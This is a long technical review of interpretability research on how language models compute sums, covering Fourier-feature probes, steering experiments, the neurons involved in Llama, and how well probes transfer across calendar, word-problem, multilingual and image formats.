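These remainders fix the last digit of 14, and circles with longer periods have to supply the rest. The short periods help separate neighbouring numbers, which lie on opposite sides of the circle of period 2. A circle of period 100 has a place for every number up to 100, but neighbours on it are only 3.6 degrees apart.

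Each circle is a Fourier feature, a pair of directions in the residual stream. To find the pair for period T, Feucht and colleagues trained two regression probes on the final token of plain additions a + b:

w_sin · h + b_sin ≈ sin(2π(a + b) / T)

w_cos · h + b_cos ≈ cos(2π(a + b) / T)

For 6 + 8 and a period of 10, the angle is 1.4 turns, the same position as 144 degrees, so the probes should output 0.59 and −0.81. The researchers tried every period up to 150. From about layer 15, the fit was good for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. Longer periods gave a strong but less distinct signal. Of these, they kept 50 and 100, which *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* had also used. When they applied these probes without retraining to calendar questions at layer 18, the sums formed circles with the same base-10 periods.

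Periodic patterns in number vectors are weak evidence by themselves. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, and even in how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear probe could read the last digit from the transformer's number vectors and did no better than chance on the LSTM's. Transferring a probe from equations to calendar questions is a harder test, but success still doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads.

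### Steering at ten times the natural size

The researchers therefore used the addition probes to change the model's answers to calendar questions. "Four months after March" has a sum of 7. If they set the circles to 6, the model should answer June in place of July. For one period, the change is:

h′ = h + (α · r · sin θ − s) · u_sin + (α · r · cos θ − c) · u_cos

Here s and c are the probes' current outputs, r = √(s² + c²) is the state's distance from the centre of the circle, and θ = 2πn/T is the angle for the new sum n. The vectors u_sin and u_cos are the probe directions, scaled to length 1. With α = 1, the state would move to the new angle and stay the same distance from the centre.

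On average, steering moved the answers to the intended months, days and hours, but the researchers had to set α to 10. Results varied by question. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but mostly failed on "three months after January".

Later layers evidently use these directions as a sum in calendar questions too. But a state ten times further out than normal is unlike anything the model usually produces, so the experiment doesn't show that the circles determine the answer at their natural size. Other parts of the state probably still push the model towards the original sum. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The swaps between tasks are better evidence that the sum at layer 18 matters, because they don't need amplification.

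The model doesn't seem to count Monday as 1. In the swaps between tasks, Feucht and colleagues got consistent results by counting Monday as 5. Steering worked best with Saturday as 0, and they had no good explanation for this. The two numberings agree, however, because if Monday is 5, Saturday is 10 and the following Friday is 16. Weekday steering used only the periods 2, 5 and 10, on which 0 and 10 have the same position, so steering to 0 through 6 is the same as steering to 10 through 16. Both numberings were still chosen to fit the results, so the weekday evidence is weaker than that for months and hours.

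### Twenty-eight neurons

If a neuron helps to write the sum, its output vector should lie largely within the output directions found by DAS. For plain addition, 28 of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18 passed the researchers' threshold. At the same threshold, 16 neurons passed for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

The researchers then set activations in layer 18 to zero, with these effects on accuracy for offsets within one cycle:

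| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 neurons removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Plain addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

Removing more than 14,000 other neurons does far less damage than removing these 28, so the damage isn't simply a result of disturbing the layer. But the model still gets a quarter to a half of the answers right without the 28, so other neurons or layers must be able to do part of the addition. That fits the earlier finding that a probe can start to read the answers to bare equations at layer 16.

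The neurons fall into groups by period. Neurons that activate in cycles of 5 also write to the circle of period 5, and the same holds for the other periods. When the model computes four hours after 18:00, each group's vectors add up to one that points to 22 on that group's circle. Two neurons deal only with whether the sum is even or odd. When both were switched off, the model shifted probability from the correct month to the months next to it.

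How these neurons combine two numbers depends on a detail of Llama's design. A neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the residual stream, called the gate and the up projection. In hour questions, 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the offset. For example, the gate of neuron 8887 responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its up projection responds to offsets such as 1, 6 and 11. Products of this kind are what adding two angles requires:

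cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

A linear probe can't form such products, so it can't compute the last digit of a sum from two separately stored numbers. In plain addition, both readings of all 28 neurons mix the two numbers, which is consistent with the low IIA for the separate inputs.

The 28 neurons also matter for other wordings of the question, though not equally for all of them. For "Today is Friday. In three days, what day will it be?" and similar prompts, accuracy was 95% in the intact model, 98% with only the 28 neurons and 50% without them. When the question was about the time of a flight, accuracy was only 39% in the intact model, 20% with only the 28 neurons and 23% without them, so that wording must also depend on other neurons in layer 18.

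Models can reuse other calculations in this way too. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses one mechanism to track the remaining length in tasks as different as writing a twelve-word sentence and formatting a table.

### The circle of months appears four layers later

Feucht and colleagues also probed for the calendar circle itself. They found it in many successive layers at the token that names the month, but at the final token, where the model produces its answer, they couldn't find it reliably until layers 22 to 25.

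| Sign of the calculation at the final token | Layer |
|---|---|
| Offset arrives, and the sum's Fourier features begin to appear in plain additions | 15 |
| Swapping the output directions changes the answer | 18 |
| Probes find the circle of months, weekdays or hours | 22–25 |

The model adds the numbers in a calendar question at the same layer as in a plain sum, then needs several more layers to turn 14 into February. A researcher who probed only for the calendar circle would put the onset at layer 22 or later and might conclude that the addition happens later in calendar questions. The onset layer therefore depends on which form of the answer is probed for. Naganna and colleagues compared formats that all end in the same kind of number token, which may partly explain why their onsets agree.

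A circle could exist at layer 18 even though the probes found one only in later layers. The probes covered only the five directions along which the states varied most, and a faint circle could lie outside them. The strongest argument that the model doesn't add on a calendar circle is still that it represents 3 and 15 differently.

*Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) reports a similar division in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Changing the month or the interval at its own token affected the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. Pushing the final token's state towards another answer worked mainly in the last third. They built each push from the average state over all questions with the same answer, so the push towards March averaged over questions with sums of 3 and 15. If the state at layer 18 holds the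 sum, this average mixes two sums, which may be one reason the push worked mainly in later layers. They did not test whether Mistral and Qwen add in base 10.

### Right sums behind wrong months

Even when the model answered a month question wrongly, swapping states into an equation produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. For "twenty months after October", the sum is 30 and the answer is June. Feucht and colleagues concluded that the model often adds correctly and then has trouble converting the sum into a month.

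A follow-up study by Todd, Haklay and colleagues, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), complicates this explanation. They tested whether tidier circles would improve the answers. They extended the month questions to sums of up to 96 and trained small adapters (sets of extra weights added to one layer) on sums of up to 24. They trained one adapter on the correct months in the usual way. The other, in layer 4, never received a correct answer. Its training only moved the input month and the offset closer to their ideal positions on the circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 20 at layer 18.

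| Model | All sums | 2–24 (trained) | 25–48 | 49–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% | 79.0% | 22.9% | 27.4% |
| Trained on correct months | 71.9% | 100.0% | 78.0% | 58.6% |
| Trained on circles | 73.3% | 96.8% | 66.9% | 67.9% |

The two adapters did about equally well, since their overall scores differ by less than the variation between training runs. Training on random planes instead of the Fourier circles lowered accuracy to 28.4%, and assigning the numbers to the wrong positions lowered it to 10.2%. The base-10 positions are therefore a useful target, which supports the original account of the mechanism.

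But the tidier circles don't explain the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied only those circles from the trained model into the original, accuracy rose to just 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most raised it to 68.9%. Those directions mainly carried the sum. Replacing their contents with the average for all questions with the same sum still gave 60.5% accuracy, while using the average for questions with the same offset gave 22.2%. Training on the inputs had sharpened the model's representation of the sum, mostly outside the planes it targeted.

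The adapter in layer 4 left all later weights unchanged, so the original upper layers can convert most sums into months if they receive a clearer signal. Adapters trained on correct months also repaired most errors on sums just beyond the training range when placed in layers 0 to 14, but hardly helped in later layers. Todd and colleagues found this surprising, since a faulty conversion should be easiest to repair after layer 18. However, retraining all the weights in layers 16 to 31 gave perfect accuracy on the trained sums and 57.3% on sums from 25 to 48.

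Both sets of results make sense if, when the model gives the wrong month, the sum behind it is often correct but represented imprecisely. In an equation, 30 only needs to score higher than the other numbers, whereas converting it to June may need a more precise representation. Comparing how sharply layer 18 represents the same sum in correctly and incorrectly answered questions would test this.

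## Probes trained on bare sums and applied to worked solutions

Feucht and colleagues fitted Fourier probes to plain sums and found that the same probes, without retraining, also picked up the sum in calendar questions. The same test works for any probe and any two prompt formats, and it is stricter than comparing onset layers. Because Naganna and colleagues trained a separate probe for each format, their shared onset doesn't show whether the formats use the same directions. In a transfer test, the directions stay fixed:

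- Shared onset: the equation probe reads equations and the story probe reads stories, from the same layer on.
- Transfer: the equation probe also reads stories.

Testing on a second format also helps to show what a probe has learned. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish three kinds of reasoning, each represented by one set of test questions. The probes were 100% accurate at layer 32 of 40. Accuracy fell to chance once the researchers removed the information about which set a question came from, how many options it had and how long the response was. This drop was inevitable, because removing the set's identity also removes the label. The experiment therefore can't separate reasoning from format, but testing the probes on new question sets for each kind of reasoning could.

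### Four ways to read one digit

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Yucheng Sun, Alessandro Stolfo and Mrinmaya Sachan trained probes in one setting and applied them in another. They used the instruction-following version of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and had it add pairs of three-digit numbers with sums below 1,000. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so the probes read only the first digit, the hundreds. Of about 320,000 additions, the model got 3,329 wrong, and in all but one of these the hundreds digit was wrong.

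For the probes, Sun and colleagues selected 800 additions, balanced between right and wrong answers, and tested on 240 of them. They compared four types of probe at every layer:

| Probe | How it turns the state h into a digit |
|---|---|
| Regression | Computes w · h + b and rounds to the nearest whole number |
| Logistic | Scores each digit with its own direction and picks the highest |
| Circular | Finds a point on a plane and converts its angle into a digit |
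| MLP | Passes h through 512 hidden units, then scores each digit |

The circular probe has two learned directions, w₁ and w₂:

θ = atan2(w₁ · h, w₂ · h)

digit = 10 · θ / 2π

The two dot products are the coordinates of a point, and atan2 gives the point's angle. If y is 0.95 and x is −0.31, the angle is 108 degrees, or three tenths of a full turn, so the digit is 3.

The regression probe failed at every layer, while the other three levelled off at about 92% accuracy in the last four or five layers. With 240 test prompts, the standard error is nearly two percentage points, so small differences between the three could be noise. The circular probe did as well as the logistic one with far fewer weights, which supports the idea that the digits lie around a circle. A plot of the states along their main directions of variation also showed a rough circle of digits at layer 25, but no separation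 between digits at layer 15.

Suppose a regression probe had only a circle to work with, and each possible hundreds digit, from 2 to 9, sat exactly at its place on that circle. The best-fitting straight scale across the circle would put 7 and 9 at the same point, and the probe would read both as 8. It would also read 2 and 4 as 3. Only 3, 5, 6 and 8 would be read correctly, for an accuracy of 50%, and noise would lower that further.

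Linear probes can therefore decode the hundreds digit as one of ten categories, but not as a quantity on a scale, from the same states. The onset layer for "the answer" also depends on whether the probe uses classification or regression, and with a regression probe, Gemma's hundreds digit would have no onset layer.

### From bare sums to the steps of a solution

Sun and colleagues then took school problems from GSM8K that require only addition and replaced the numbers with random three-digit ones. In one problem, Sarah buys 771, 611 and 505 pounds of three kinds of flour and already has 758 pounds of a fourth. The model had to write each step as an equation, and the researchers applied the probes at the equals sign of one step per solution, 685 steps in all.

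The accuracy of probes trained on steps in worked solutions rose sharply between layers 15 and 20, while accuracy rose more gradually for probes trained on bare sums. The logistic and MLP probes reached about 92%, as on bare sums, and the circular probe reached about 85%.

For the transfer test, the researchers used error detectors, which predict whether the model's digit will be wrong. One kind combines two probes, one for the digit the model will write and one for the correct digit, and reports an error when their predictions differ. Another is a single MLP classifier. Detectors trained and tested on bare sums were mostly over 90% accurate. Applied to the worked solutions without retraining, they reached about 85%, nearly as good as detectors trained on the solutions themselves. In a practical test, the best detector flagged 200 of the 685 steps, and 178 of those were wrong. Asking the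 model to redo a flagged step corrected at most 12% of the errors.

This transfer is good evidence that the surrounding story and earlier steps don't change the relevant directions much. It is weaker evidence about formats, because the text just before the probed token is an equation in both settings. Even the "bare" sums began with an English request naming the two numbers, which the model then wrote out as an equation. A single classifier could also succeed without decoding any digits, by detecting that the model was close to a tie between two answers.

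An experiment in the paper's appendix tests the digits directly and with less similar text. The model solved the problems as a list of steps in its own words, and Sun and colleagues applied digit probes trained on bare sums of numbers with three to five digits. The probes read the token just before the first digit of each result. These are the accuracies at each probe's best layer:

| Probe trained on bare sums | Digit the model will write | Correct digit |
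|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 87% | 64% |
| MLP | 85% | 69% |
| Circular | 66% | 49% |
| Regression | 3% | 5% |

The logistic probe reaches 87%, so the directions for the digit about to be written largely carry over from bare sums to worked solutions. However, each probe's best layer is probably near the top, so this transfer, like the neurons the formats share, may reflect only a common way of writing the answer. Measuring transfer at layer 15 or 16, where the digit first becomes readable in worked steps, would be more informative.

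Reading the correct digit is a better test when the model is about to write a different one, because the shared output stage can't then explain a success. About half of the free-form steps were wrong. Even if the MLP probe read every correct step perfectly, its 69% accuracy means it found the correct digit in at least 38% of the wrong steps. On bare sums, the best probes read the correct digit over 90% of the time, so by the same reasoning they read it in at least 80% of the wrong sums. Some information about the correct result carries over between the settings, but much less reliably than the digit the model is about to write.

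A probe that adds the operands itself could also transfer. This looks unlikely in Gemma because MLP probes read each operand digit with 88% to 100% accuracy at layer 5, far earlier than the layers where any probe could read the sum well.

### A code for numbers that lasts through the layers

Probes can also be moved from one layer to another. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, later published as *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2026), did this for numbers in the prompt, reading each number at its own token. Their probe gives every candidate number n a score:

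score(n) = (W_out · s(n)) · (W_in · h)

Here s(n) is a fixed list of sines and cosines of n at different frequencies, and training adjusts the two matrices. The probe computes the pattern for 158 from the formula, so it doesn't need training examples of 158, as an ordinary classifier would. The researchers could therefore test it on 100 numbers absent from its training data.

In six Llama, OLMo and Phi models, such probes read numbers in ordinary text, including recipes, dates and medical codes, with over 90% accuracy at most layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe fitted at one layer also worked very well on nearby layers, but not on the first or last layer. Štefánik and colleagues trained probes on all layers but one and tested them on the layer left out. In three models, accuracy was 95% to 100% for every intermediate layer.

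The residual stream explains much of this. Štefánik and colleagues probed the parts of each layer in Llama 3.2 1B and found that the attention output largely broke the wave pattern, the MLP block partly restored it, and the residual stream did most to keep the code constant.

The model only has to store 226 to keep it readable at the token 226, but it must subtract 68 from 226 before the result, 158, can be read at the final token. To follow results, Štefánik and colleagues used prompts such as "The result of 226 − 68 is" and trained new probes at each layer. In Llama 3.2 3B, the numbers the probes read were on average closer to the correct result in deeper layers, but some layers reversed earlier progress. In over 10% of division problems, the result was readable at the fourth layer but not at the fifth.

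They also report that at least one layer's probe read the correct result in 94% of the divisions that the model got wrong. This figure can't be taken at face value, because with a probe at each of 28 layers, there are many chances to match a small quotient by luck.

 That figure is weak evidence that the model had found the answer and lost it.

The probes for results were newly trained, so the experiments don't show whether a probe trained on operands can also read results. If it can, researchers could apply one fixed probe to the final token at every layer and in every format. The onset would then be the layer where the result appears in an encoding known in advance, and it would depend less on how well each layer's own probe had trained.

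Štefánik and colleagues found that probes trained on synthetic sums read numbers poorly in ordinary text, while probes trained on ordinary text worked well on both. The second result suggests that the model uses a shared code for numbers in both kinds of text. A probe trained only on sums probably also relies on features that happen to be constant in sums but vary elsewhere. So if a probe trained on equations failed on word problems, that wouldn't show that the model represents the answers differently. Researchers would also have to train a probe on word problems and test it on equations, or train on a mixture of formats and test on one left out.

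### Values that appear only during the reasoning

A worked solution also spreads a calculation over many tokens, so we can ask at which token a value becomes readable, as well as at which layer. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, using short chains of equations with single-digit values, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". After three solved examples, the model writes out the steps and then the answer.

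They trained a linear classifier for every token, layer and variable, on 10,000 problems, and tested it on 2,000 others that shared no expressions with the training set. If 1 + 2 appeared in training, it never appeared in the test. They then looked for the first token at which a probe at any layer exceeded 90%:

t\* = the earliest token t for which the best layer's accuracy is above 0.9

Three of their five problem types gave these results in Qwen2.5-7B:

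| Problem | Value | Steps needed | Best accuracy before the reasoning | Best accuracy during it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2; A = ? | B | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| | A | 1 | 35.8% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ? | B | 1 | 47.7% | 100% |
| | A | 2 | 17.2% | 100% |
| | C (not needed) | 1 | 43.7% | 23.7% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ? | C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| | B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
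| | A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

Probe accuracy passes 90% before the reasoning starts only for B = 2, which the problem states outright. It passes 90% during the reasoning for every value that takes at least one step and contributes to the answer, and never does for C, which the answer doesn't need. Kudo and colleagues found the same order in all nine models they tested on "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3".

The result for B depends partly on the 90% threshold. In that problem, the probes read B before the reasoning with 50% to 67% accuracy in the four Qwen models, and with 29% to 37% in the Llama, Yi and Mistral models. At Naganna and colleagues' threshold of 50%, B would count as readable before the reasoning in every Qwen model and in none of the others. The result for A is much less sensitive to the threshold, since the probes read A before the reasoning with at most 26% accuracy in any model.

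Probe accuracy also depends on what the model has to write next. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy for B before the reasoning rose from about 50% to 70% when the solution format began directly with "B = 5". When the model had to answer "A = 6" immediately, it got only 78% of the problems right, and probe accuracy for A peaked at 81%.

### Computed now, or about to be written

In Qwen2.5-7B, B passes 90% one token before the model writes the 5. A probe there might be reading the word the model is about to write, whether or not the model has settled on an answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the upcoming word from the final answer using logic puzzles in which the model names a wrong candidate before the right one. Just before the wrong name, a probe on Qwen3.5-4B identified that name 97% of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right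 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. With Qwen3-8B and general-knowledge questions, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

For a sum, the two readings largely coincide, because the digit about to be written is the result. The model might still have worked out B earlier, in a form the probes missed. Kudo and colleagues tested this by patching, replacing the model's states for one equation, four layers at a time, with states from a problem with other numbers. Patching "B = 2 + 3" in the original problem had almost no effect on the 5 that Qwen2.5-7B later wrote, but patching the same equation in the written reasoning did affect it. Once the model had written "B = 5", the next step depended on that result and no longer on 2 + 3. Other model families depended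 weakly on the original problem.

When a question needs no calculation, a probe can sometimes predict the answer before the reasoning begins. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) probes for a yes or no at the last token before the reasoning, using the difference between the average states for the two answers. According to Kudo and colleagues, an earlier version of the work could predict the answer for tasks such as judging statements about sports, but did poorly on logical deduction. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) likewise found that early signals of the final answer were coarse, and strongest where a task depends more on meaning than on explicit steps.

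An onset layer therefore has to be stated for a particular token. At the end of "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", no layer holds A in a form that a linear probe can read reliably. Naganna and colleagues' onset at layer 19 applies to problems that the model finishes in a single pass. In a worked solution, each step has its own onset, and Kudo and colleagues' measure, which takes the best layer at each token, doesn't show whether these onsets fall at the same depth. The sharp rise between layers 15 and 20 in Gemma came from data that pooled steps from different points in the solutions, so the depths may well be similar. Measuring the onset separately for the first, second and third steps would show whether they are.

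## The same problem in other languages and in images

The three formats that share an onset in Llama models are all in English and use digits for numbers. A school problem in Hindi, a sum in Spanish number words or a picture of an equation is a much larger change in format.

No study of other languages or images has used a linear probe and a stated threshold to locate an onset layer for the answer, as Naganna and colleagues did. The closest are *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which used the logit lens to follow the answer through the layers in 11 languages, and *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which trained a probe at every layer to read a count from a picture. The other studies measure only which neurons, features, weights or attention heads the different forms of a problem share.

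### Sums in number words

The smallest of these changes is to spell out the numbers. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,000 additions and subtractions in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, testing 13 base models from six families. For each form, they ranked the MLP neurons at the final token by how much they mattered when a plus sign became a minus sign, and kept the top 1%.

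| Form | Example | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the neurons for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 44 + 22 = | 87.4% | |
| English | forty-four plus twenty-two equals | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | quarantaquattro più ventidue fa | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Random lists of this length would overlap by 0.005. An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons on one list are also on the other, and 0.069 means about an eighth.

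Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the trend in Italian could be due to chance. Within a model, answers were more often right on problems that activated the digit neurons more strongly. When a problem hardly activated them, the answer was almost always wrong.

Two features of the design probably lower the overlap. The lists for number words come mostly from wrong answers, whereas Naganna and colleagues kept only correct ones. Each prompt also began with a solved example in the same form, so the models probably answered in words. A neuron that raises the score of the token 66 doesn't help write "sixty" or "sesenta", so the lists would differ even if the addition were identical.

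### The answer's rank in eleven languages

Liu and colleagues avoided the second problem because their answers are in digits in every language. They used MGSM, which contains 250 GSM8K problems translated into ten other languages, and three Qwen-based models that DeepSeek trained to reason in writing. They made each model reason in the language of the question, cut the reasoning off at various points, and asked for an immediate answer. The largest model's accuracy, averaged over these points, was 75% in English and 38% in Swahili.

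Liu and colleagues then recorded how high the logit lens ranked the first token of the correct answer at each layer. Within a model, the curves for all 11 languages had nearly the same shape. They concluded that the model forms its answer in largely the same way whatever the language.

The curves are weaker evidence than they look. Qwen models write numbers one digit at a time, so the lens was tracking a single digit. Once a layer ranks all ten digits above the other tokens in a vocabulary of more than 100,000, the correct digit rises from a rank in the thousands into the top ten, even without any calculation. This would happen at the same depth in English and Swahili if the model prepares its output at fixed layers.

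Comparisons of layers across languages also depend on the method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) used two kinds of measurement to identify the language of a model's intermediate states. The two gave different results for the same states, and the signal based on decoding words generally appeared in later layers.

### Features swapped between languages

*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) looks for shared features in five models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's internal vector by combining a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions are called features, and many respond to something recognisable, such as the full stop after a final answer.

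Each model worked through the MGSM problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, writing out its reasoning. Bogdanov and Huang kept only the problems that a model solved in all six languages. Their autoencoders used 128 features at a time, from a dictionary of 8,192 to 12,288. Their main measure was the share of those 128 features that were active in both languages of a pair at matching points in the same problem.

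They also trained a second autoencoder for each layer, with an added training objective that favors similar features for the same problem in every language. The last column below gives the number of layers where this made features easier to exchange between languages.

| Model | Problems kept | Layers tested | Features shared by two languages | Layers where the second autoencoder helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
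| Gemma-3-4B | 137 | 15–30 | 87–96% | 0 of 16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 151 | 16–26 | 11–62%, rising with depth | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 202 | 21–34 | 13–51%, rising with depth | 14 of 14 |
| Phi-3-mini | 63 | 1–20 | 1–17% | 7 of 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | 11–27 | 4–6% | 7 of 17 |

How much the languages share therefore depends heavily on the model, and models of similar size can fall at opposite ends of the range. The depth at which the languages' internal states are most alike also varies. Bogdanov and Huang measured this depth first to choose which layers to test, and found it near the top of the stack in four models but around layer 9 in Phi.

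To test whether shared features are interchangeable, they took the model's state at one token of, for example, a German solution. For every feature also active at the matching token of the French solution, they replaced the German strength with the French one, then measured how much the prediction at the end of the reasoning changed per swapped feature. Strengths from a different problem changed the prediction more than strengths from the same problem in 12 of 14 comparisons, and shuffled strengths did so in 13 of 14. So in most cases the shared features carry some information about the particular problem.

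Gemma was one of the exceptions. With its ordinary autoencoder, swapping in feature strengths from a different problem changed the prediction no more than swapping in strengths from the same problem. Its 90% sharing may come largely from features that are active on almost any school problem. The swaps also changed Gemma's most likely next token about a third of the time, so the same features can be active in two languages at strengths that aren't interchangeable.

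Llama's low figure is also hard to interpret because its autoencoders had about a seventh as much training data as those for Qwen3-4B. Bogdanov and Huang matched tokens by counting back from the end of the reasoning, so the 40th token from the end may belong to different steps in German and Chinese. But the same matching produced far more sharing in Qwen, so it can't easily explain the whole difference between the models.

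The second autoencoder made the languages' states look more alike at almost every layer, most of all in Llama. But the swaps were often no less disruptive, so similar-looking states are poor evidence of a shared computation.

Few of the most consistently shared features appear to do arithmetic. Most respond to the punctuation that closes an answer, the verb that introduces it ("is", "ist", "es") or the start of a reasoning step. The study is good evidence that models differ in how much they share between languages, but it provides little evidence about whether they add the same way in each language.

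### Weights selected for mathematics

Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, compared individual weights in Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. They used GSM8K problems in English and in machine translations into German, French and Hindi. Every weight received a score, added up over the prompts:

score = |weight| × size of the input that the weight multiplies

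In each layer, they listed the weights that scored highest on mathematics problems, such as the top 1%, and made a second list from general questions or reading-comprehension texts. They treated weights that appeared only on the first list as specific to mathematics.

The sets for different languages partly overlapped. The overlap was greatest in the intermediate layers and was at about chance level in the first and last few. English had the largest set and Hindi the smallest, roughly in line with the models' accuracy in each language.

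The way the weights were selected could produce some of this pattern. The score measures how strongly a model uses a weight, not whether the weight affects the answer. A weight that responds to dollar signs or numerals would qualify in all four languages. The absolute size of a weight is also the same in every language, so the lists are related from the start. The baseline for chance ignores this, since it assumes independent random lists. If each list holds a share p of the weights, the expected overlap is about:

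p(1 − p) / (2 − p(1 − p))

That is 0.005 for lists of 1% and 0.07 for lists of 15%. A stricter baseline would apply the same selection to two kinds of text without mathematics.

The overlap score also depends on how many weights are selected for each language. If English had 300 selected weights and Hindi 100, their overlap could not exceed 0.33, even if the English set included every Hindi weight. Shomali and colleagues found that Hindi overlapped more with German and French than with English. They suggest two possible explanations: set size, and a representation shared by the non-English languages. Dividing the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller set would help distinguish between them.

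The selected weights do matter for mathematics. In Llama 3.1 8B, setting the weights from the 1% lists to zero cut GSM8K accuracy by 96% to 98% of its original value in each language, while reading-comprehension scores fell by 4% to 8%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because GSM8K requires the model to write a long, correct solution, while the reading test is multiple choice. In Qwen3 4B, removing about 16,000 weights raised the English GSM8K score by 19%, mainly because the model followed the required output format better, so some of the "mathematical" weights evidently affect how a solution is written.

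These tests treated each language separately. A more direct test of whether the languages share weights for arithmetic would remove the weights selected in English and measure how much worse the model does arithmetic in Hindi.

### A sum as text and as a picture

A vision-language model has an image encoder that turns patches of a picture into vectors, which enter the language model's layers alongside the vectors for text tokens. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three such models the same five tasks as images and as text: counting objects, two-number arithmetic, ordering coloured objects, recalling facts about people and landmarks, and judging the mood of a scene. Some of the team also worked on the bare-equation study.

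For arithmetic, each image showed only the written problem, in black on white. Qwen2-7B-VL solved 99% of the problems as text but 68% as images, and Gemma-3-12B solved 99% as text and 88% as images. Pixtral-12B solved only about a quarter in either form.

For each task and form, Nikankin and colleagues found the smallest set of top-ranked attention heads and neurons that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. On average, the text and picture circuits shared only 18% of their components. The researchers then put part of one form's circuit into the other's:

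| Part of the prompt | Components shared | Effect of exchanging this part of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The sum or scene itself | Almost none | As bad as using random components |
| The question about it | 12% | Small |
| The final token | 38% | Small |

The picture circuits were about twice as large as the text circuits, and that difference alone limits how much the two can overlap. The exchange shows that different neurons can perform the same function at the final token, which makes it more informative than the count. Low overlap there is therefore no reason to expect a different onset layer.

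The internal states for a picture gradually become more like those for the equivalent text, layer by layer, and the paper gives no single layer at which the two align. The similarity is usually high only in later layers, after the model has moved information from the picture to later tokens. Nikankin and colleagues therefore copied the picture's states from later layers back into earlier ones and ran the model again. Accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about a third of the gap with text.

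They attribute the gain to text-like states arriving earlier. To control for the extra computation, they did the same to text prompts, where the gain was smaller in about 79% of cases. This control is weak for arithmetic, because a model that already solves 99% of the sums as text has almost no room to improve. The best arithmetic results in Qwen2-7B-VL also came from copying from layer 11 of 28, which is not a late layer, to layer 7.

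Newer models still do worse on pictures than on text, though the gap is smaller in mathematics. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B solves 96.7% of a set of mathematics problems given as text and 94.0% given as pictures. One of the models it examined had read the text correctly in 92% of the picture problems it got wrong.

The probe results in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* suggest another cause, at least for counting. The paper tested models on pictures with an unexpected number of something, such as a dog with five legs, and the models often gave the familiar number. In 62.5% of these failures in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe at some intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above one half before the familiar count overtook it. The probes were small neural networks, so they may have done some of the computation themselves.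 Even so, the layer where the correct count first became readable would have been a poor guide to the model's answer.

### How far the Llama result might extend

In equations, code and English word problems, the numbers reach the model as single tokens, and the answer is also a single number token. Changing the language or using an image can remove these properties. A German story with its numbers in digits keeps both. In Llama-3-8B its onset could well be at layer 19 too, provided the model understands the story before attention fetches the numbers in layers 15 and 16. With Spanish number words, the model has to assemble "cuarenta y cuatro" from several tokens before it can use 44, and a picture of the sum requires still more processing.

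There is less evidence that these results extend to other model families. The same autoencoder method found about 5% sharing between languages in Llama and about 90% in Gemma, so results from one family are a poor guide to another. The claim that formats share neurons is also more likely to fail than the claim that they share an onset. Even between text formats in Llama, many important neurons are specific to one format, and the picture experiments show that separate neurons can play the same role at the final token.

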